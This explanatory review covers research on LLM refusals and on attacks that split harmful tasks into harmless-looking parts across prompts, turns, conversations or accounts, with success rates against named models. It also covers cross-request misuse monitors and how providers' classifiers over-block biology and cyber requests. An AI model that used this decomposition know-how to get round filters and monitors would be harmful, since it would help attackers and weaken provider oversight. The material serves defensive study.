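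*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) traced refusals in Qwen2.5-7B to the word that names the harmful concept, from which the signal spreads to later words. Its examples include "hack" and "steal", which are tasks, and "porn", which is a topic. Both verbs are already suspicious, so these examples reveal little about a harmless verb such as "make".

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found a clearer case of refusal without a harmful task. They studied posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts, which call for support and usually don't ask for dangerous information. Llama-3.1-8B did not really engage with 9.5–18.9% of these posts, depending on the dataset. A refusal direction built from unrelated harmful requests predicted which posts those would be, with AUROCs of 0.88–0.93. They then tested removing the direction on a selection of posts that included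 all the ones the model had not engaged with. The rate of non-engagement in that selection fell from 29.6–39.1% to at most 0.7%.

However, the replies didn't become safer. Among replies to Reddit posts, the share with at least one flaw, such as overlooking the poster's distress, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. The direction had been blocking replies that the model was poorly equipped to write.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) maps the later part of the process in more detail. The researchers removed the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B and looked for the connections needed to rebuild it. They found that 699 of 260,956 candidate connections recovered 98.8% of the signal. They caution that the model may not form the signal this way when it reads a request, so the result doesn't show whether a topic, a task or a combination of the two started it.

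Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers, and found 110. Of these, 77 were inactive on the prompts where they mattered. When the researchers left those 77 alone and removed only the others, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 out of 861. The inactive features had apparently switched on to replace the missing ones. A graph of the intact model wouldn't show these backups. Because they can take over, a feature can contribute to a refusal even if suppressing it changes nothing.

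## Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

In the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the whole harmful request was always in one message, even when the user disguised the topic. A user can also split a harmful task into several smaller requests. The model has the information it needs to combine them only if they all arrive in one conversation, because no single request is harmful by itself.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) split two harmful tasks into parts, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon. They gave nine commercial models the same parts in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new conversation for each part. An attack succeeded if the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 37.4% for separate conversations, 26% for the single conversation and still 18.7% for the single prompt. Many models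 are therefore safer when they receive the parts together, although GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no meaningful difference.

### When the model can see every part

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful goal that they have to piece together. They divided each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into two, three or four fragments, none of which stated the full request. In the two-fragment version, one fragment might name an action and the other its target, like "make" and "bomb". They scattered the fragments through the text of old books and ended with a neutral question asking the model to put the facts together. As a control, they hid the original request in the text in one piece.

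These are the shares of replies that a judge considered safe, averaged over 15 models:

| | Fragments only | 16,000 tokens of text | 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request in one fragment | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments, each building on the last | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request caused most of the drop in safe replies, and the drop was already large with no surrounding text. Results varied widely between models. With two fragments and no other text, GPT-OSS-120B replied safely 91% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 7% of the time.

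A reply counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful goal, so the "safe" replies include failed attempts as well as refusals. To see how often a model fails to assemble the fragments, Fu and colleagues split harmless goals in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed these goals correctly at least 95% of the time. It therefore probably gave few of its safe replies because it failed to assemble the fragments, and it had recovered the harmful goal when it gave unsafe ones.

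But splitting may not explain the whole drop. The control used the AdvBench requests word for word, while the fragments were newly written. AdvBench has been a standard safety test since 2023, so models may be unusually good at refusing its exact sentences. A fairer control would state the whole goal in one fragment, in the same style as the others.

The written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B gives some idea of which step failed. Fu and colleagues sorted its replies to fragmented requests in 16,000 tokens of text, at three settings for how long the model reasons:

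| Reasoning effort | Safe | Assembled the goal but missed the harm | Answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Missing the harm in an assembled goal is a combination failure, while answering with a warning looks more like an action failure. Longer reasoning reduced both, but it reduced combination failures much more. A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what it computes, so these proportions are only rough.

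More safety training also helped, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests. A small reasoning model based on Qwen gave safe replies to 34.2% of the fragmented requests. Two versions with extra safety training reached 82.3% and 55.0%, but their refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. An update on the project from SoS-VO, a security research website, reports that system prompts telling the model to be careful also made refusals more common but caused over-refusal in some models.

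### Harmfulness over the course of a conversation

Many attacks spread a harmful goal over a conversation that begins innocently. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) generated such attacks with three existing automated methods and examined what happens inside three small open models during them. They built harmfulness directions by comparing harmful goals with harmless ones on the same topics, then measured how well each direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones at different turns.

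The separation was weak in the early turns and generally improved as the conversation went on, especially in the middle and later layers. To test whether the models were using the earlier turns, Husieva and Alvarez kept only the user's latest message, and separation usually got worse. It also got worse when they kept all the text but merged it into one message. The models' activations therefore seem to reflect information gathered over several turns, which a model would need in order to combine the parts.

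A flaw in the test could produce some of the same pattern. The researchers matched topics when they built the directions but not when they tested them. The harmful test goals included weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones included the entry fee for the Grand Canyon and how to cook a turkey. As an attack moves towards its goal, the dangerous topic becomes easier to see, so a direction that detected only the topic would also improve. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. Testing the directions on harmless conversations that gradually approach the same dangerous topics would help rule this out.

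They also compared the harmfulness directions with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, and found only a weak relationship. They take this as evidence that the attacks work without hiding the harm from the model, as in an action failure. But an attack can fail because the model refuses or because its answer is poor, so the success direction is an imperfect substitute for a refusal direction. They didn't steer the models, so they can't show that the harmfulness signal affected the replies.

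The three attack methods produced noticeably different harmfulness directions, and a direction from one method usually worked less well on another. This may partly explain why probes trained on single prompts do badly on long conversations.

### When the parts are in separate conversations

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a well-guarded model can help someone who never asks it the harmful question. The attacker in the tests has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model writes smaller questions for the strong one, then uses the replies to answer the original question.

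This is only a fair test if the weak model can't answer the question by itself and the strong one refuses it. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those on which three capable models agreed about the answer, a safety-trained model refused, and weak models usually failed. Only 50 biology questions survived. The table gives the share that the attacker answered correctly, with a refusal counting as a wrong answer:

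| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks best, and it was also where splitting the task outperformed the best jailbreak by the widest margin. On several other models, an ordinary jailbreak worked about as well as splitting, or better.

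GPT-5 helped less than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% suggests. The multiple-choice questions were adapted from a test with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The researchers measure a strong model's help as the attacker's score minus the score the weak model gets alone, which was close to chance. By that measure, GPT-5 added roughly 25 percentage points, which is still a lot for a model that refused almost every question when asked directly.

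Not all the parts looked harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. The attack still succeeded because the attacker needed only enough information to choose the right option.

Kothamasu and colleagues tried to remove such telltale parts when they built DecompBench, a benchmark for agents. It has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, each split into six parts on average. The split is meant to ensure that no part contains both a capability and the details that would make it harmful. Three safety classifiers, given each part in isolation, classified 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts as harmless. One person labelled a sample of 150 and agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time.

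The researchers gave seven agents each task whole and then in parts, clearing the conversation after every part. An agent "refused" a split task if it declined any part, and succeeded only if it met every condition of the harmful task:

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
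| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, such as sending a badly formed command to a database. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the failures. The two strongest agents succeeded less often than the smaller models from the same companies. They refused more often, but that explains at most about half of the difference. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these two agents' failures to overthinking.

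Even when every part of a task looks very innocent, the attacker runs some risk that a filter will flag one. If a filter passes 97% of parts and its flags fall at random, it will flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). That is close to the highest refusal rate in the table. Random flags would be a poor way to stop attacks, though, because the flagged part may be no more harmful than the others.

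Clearing the conversation didn't undo the changes the agent had made to files and database records in earlier parts, so a system that inspected the workplace might have been able to reconstruct the task. A chatbot that only answers questions may leave no such evidence.

### Why judging single requests isn't enough

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no filter on individual replies can prevent this kind of misuse, because a user can collect permitted replies from separate conversations and combine them elsewhere. They recommended treating it as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

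Suppose that for every malicious user who asks for one part of a harmful task, 10,000 harmless users ask for the same part. A filter that sees only the request has to treat them all alike, because they sent the same text. Refusing would block 10,000 harmless users to stop one malicious user, while answering would help the malicious user. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the text shows who is malicious.

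The full set of parts can be much more telling. Suppose the service has 10 million harmless users, so that 1 in 1,000 asks for any given part, and the task has three parts. If harmless users chose their questions independently, the expected number who asked for all three would be

10,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.01.

Harmless users may also ask for several of the parts, because one person's questions are often related, as a chemistry student's would be. Without this overlap, an account that asked for the full set would almost certainly belong to the attacker. But if a tenth of the 10,000 people who ask for the first part also ask for the second, and a tenth of those ask for the third, then 100 harmless users have the full set. The odds against an account being malicious fall from 10,000-to-1 for the first part to 100-to-1 for the full set, which would justify a closer look at the account but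 not an automatic ban.

Separating topic from intent more accurately within each request wouldn't help, because the topic and intent that matter are those of the whole task. A model that answers one harmless part hasn't failed at recognition, combination or action.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, put the argument in mathematical form. They measure a leak by how much a set of replies raises the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question:

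leak = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before).

If the attacker goes from 25% to 75% confidence, the leak is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. Because the logarithm is multiplied by the final confidence, a rise from 10% to 90% counts for far more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold. In tests on biology questions, a small Mistral model obtained an average leak of 0.95 by asking for parts, compared with 0.43 using a standard jailbreak, and it triggered fewer safety flags.

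To guarantee safety by this measure, a defence has to limit the total expected leak over all its replies. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that randomly returns blank replies, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could reveal in the worst case. They prove that any defence with such a guarantee makes the model less useful, because harmless users also want the information that would help the attacker.

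### Monitoring across requests

The matching remedy is to judge requests together. Even within one conversation, this improves detection. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors, which are separate models that watch an agent and flag suspected misuse, on 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless ones. These are results for monitors based on Google's Gemma 4, each allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations:

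| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks together, with the full history | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full history | 94% | 43% |

A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attack. Most mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. Setting the thresholds in advance lowered the scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

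The first row is surprisingly high for tasks whose parts are supposed to look harmless. This is probably because the agent's own message can reveal what it is about to do even when the user's request doesn't. The monitors were worse at recognizing when an agent had refused. When the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still raised a flag 28–48% of the time with most of the models tested.

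To monitor several conversations, the provider must link them to one user. In the covert-misuse benchmark, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions and gave them to a classifier together. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, AUROC rose from 0.71 when classifying single questions to 0.86 when classifying users. A smaller classifier they trained on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. When attackers mixed in many harmless questions, false alarms rose sharply for every classifier.

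Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record of what each user has obtained. Experts list the components that an attack needs, and a model checks which of them appear in the replies from each conversation. The detector flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. Repeated or irrelevant conversations add nothing to the record. Like the additive models of refusal, Magnet compares a sum with a threshold, but it adds up parts from different conversations instead of words in one request. It ignores the user's stated purpose, which Isak and Dressman consider too easy to fake.

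On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A rival method that had a model read each user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and 94.5% of its flags were correct. Magnet can detect only attacks whose components someone has listed beforehand, and the test covered only two kinds of attack.

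An attacker can also split a task across several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that looks for related requests across accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any user. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step or pass through with little delay.

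Researchers tested a new monitor by hiding cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught people who tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts.

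False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. One of the simulations contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means interrupting about 400 harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same rate would interrupt about 147 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A provider could reduce the damage by sending flagged cases to human reviewers, as some companies do before acting against an account, but the reviewers would then read many innocent users' conversations.

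Linking requests also becomes harder as attackers adapt. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details or device information to connect accounts, though they haven't tested this. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker could give different parts of a task to different models. If those models belong to different companies, no company would see all the parts.

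## How deployed systems handle topic and intent

Besides relying on the model's reading of each request, a company that runs a chatbot can score the replies, block a whole topic, or investigate the account that sent the message. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three, partly because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell a user's purpose from the text.

### Scoring the reply instead of the request

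OpenAI's earlier models learned to either comply fully or refuse, based on the request. Yuan and colleagues argue that this approach is brittle because the decision depends heavily on the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 answered one of two firework questions and refused the other, although both asked for the same figures. The approach also works badly for *dual-use* questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Many questions about viruses are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in full, so a model that can only comply or refuse will either turn away students or give out laboratory details.

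Their alternative, *safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, scores what the model writes. The model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's safety policy and then choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1, and

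reward = helpfulness × safety.

A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering something safer. These invented scores for the firework question show how the formula works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
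| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The first reply gets no reward, however useful it would be. The last one scores slightly higher than a perfectly safe reply, so their ranking depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline cases.

GPT-5's actual reply resembled the third row. It withheld the currents and resistances, referred the user to fireworks standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

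Safe-completion training still takes some account of intent. Both scoring models receive the request as well as the reply, and under the policy the model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information is normally allowed. But the model no longer has to guess at a user's unstated purpose. It still has to consider topic and task together, because the policy's test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions for stealing a car.

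### Results for benign, dual-use and malicious requests

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, and each tested model answered every prompt four times. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had safe-completion training.

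| Apparent intent | Safety, experimental pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, experimental pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | similar | small gain | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | similar | gain of over 1 point on a 1–4 scale | 10 points higher |

In the experimental pair, safety improved only where the intent was unclear, as we would expect if guessing the intent had been the problem. GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts is harder to attribute to the method, because the experimental pair showed no such gain and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

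On the 1–4 helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more informatively, which the training rewarded. The rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts doesn't mean that the model gave more help with crimes.

Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy gave safe-completion training some independent support. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins.

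The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two experimental models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

These results are the best practical argument against making safety depend on inferred intent. But legitimate experts also lose access to details they need. A licensed fireworks technician who asks GPT-5 for the ignition figures won't get them, because the model can't verify that the user is a technician. Scoring replies one at a time also does little to stop someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

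### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic took a much blunter approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers checked each request, much like a filter that blocks the word "bomb". If one flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this would happen for most requests about biology and chemistry.

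Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while the company refined the classifiers.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because the new models could do more real scientific work and it worried about well-resourced users with harmful aims. In one test, models of Fable's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy needs this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Harmless and harmful projects can even involve the same laboratory work. For example,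 making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users and all the blocked subjects, including cybersecurity, so it is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hindered people who work in biology. A biology teacher could have had most questions redirected without noticeably changing the figure.

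In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The new version cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could then help with more everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, and with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

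The 85% figure suggests that the original block caught many requests that Anthropic didn't consider dangerous. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic says only that, in its checks, the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

Questions redirected from Fable aren't evidence of how the model represents topic and intent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that prompts flagged by a classifier never reached Fable. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Outside testers who didn't check the log could easily have mistaken Opus's answers for Fable's. Fable might have distinguished a student's question from a weapon maker's perfectly well, but the intercepted requests couldn't show whether it did.

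### Sorting tasks within one topic

For cybersecurity, Anthropic designed its classifiers to respond to the task as well as the topic. Anthropic sorts requests on the subject into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | writing malware, disabling a power system | blocked |
| High-risk dual use | testing a network by breaking into it, developing exploits | blocked for now |
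| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | many allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | allowed, apart from errors |

Fable's classifiers should block a request to write malware and allow a request to analyse it, although both requests have the same topic. This is the closest example in a deployed system to the difference between making a bomb and detecting one.

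The second row shows where this approach stops working. Professional security testers break into networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, so their tasks look the same as an attacker's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. Fable 5 can't verify either from a request, so it blocks both groups until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows.

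Topic and intent don't fully determine the category either. A request to find flaws in a program counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find them, and as high-risk if only Fable could. Two users could send the same message for the same reason, and the right response could still differ depending on how hard the flaws are to find.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers acceptable, because a classifier that has to catch nearly all the dangerous ones will also catch some that resemble them. It calls these extra blocks a *safety margin*, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 was better than Fable 5 at cyber tasks, so Anthropic again chose a wide margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Opus 5's. How often a deployed system refuses harmless requests therefore depends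 both on how much risk the company will accept and on how well the system separates topic from intent.

### When the text doesn't reveal the purpose

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users like these rarely announce a harmful aim, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

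In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

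A researcher used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The researcher also told Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research program. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these compounds were new and could become either drugs or poisons.

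The account-level evidence revealed affiliations, locations and efforts to hide them, which no single request would have shown. It didn't establish why the scientists wanted the results. Anthropic says it does not assert that they intended harm, so Engadget's headline goes further than the evidence. The company banned the toxin researcher's account for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, which didn't require determining the researcher's purpose.

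Even the user may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Biopreparat program employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could describe the work to a chatbot honestly and still be wrong about what it was for.

Account evidence showed intent much more clearly in a case of fraud. An app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The deception and the way the studio made money from it became clear only when Anthropic examined the operation as a whole.

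Investigating accounts is also difficult. One account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history couldn't be read as one person's. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected to the chikungunya request, the platform's operator returned within days. A link to a suspicious institution isn't enough to identify misuse either. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

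Outsiders also can't easily check these judgements, because Anthropic withholds the institutions' names, the countries and many technical details. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and says they aren't typical, so they don't show how often users hide a harmful purpose or how often an investigation implicates an innocent scientist.

### Checking who the user is

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harms of highly technical biology, because nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. It now wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to people it has vetted. *Expanding support for scientists* says that Fable models will keep blocking professional biology and drug development, and that the company is working with the US government on separate access for life scientists. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations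 can use the model of that name, Anthropic's most capable for cybersecurity and life sciences research, through verification programs.

Vetting would help the fireworks technician and the professional security tester, whose requests are legitimate because of who they are. It helps less when a qualified scientist does dangerous work. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher with a credible institutional background spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave only limited help, mostly clerical. A check of credentials alone might have let the researcher use a much stronger model.
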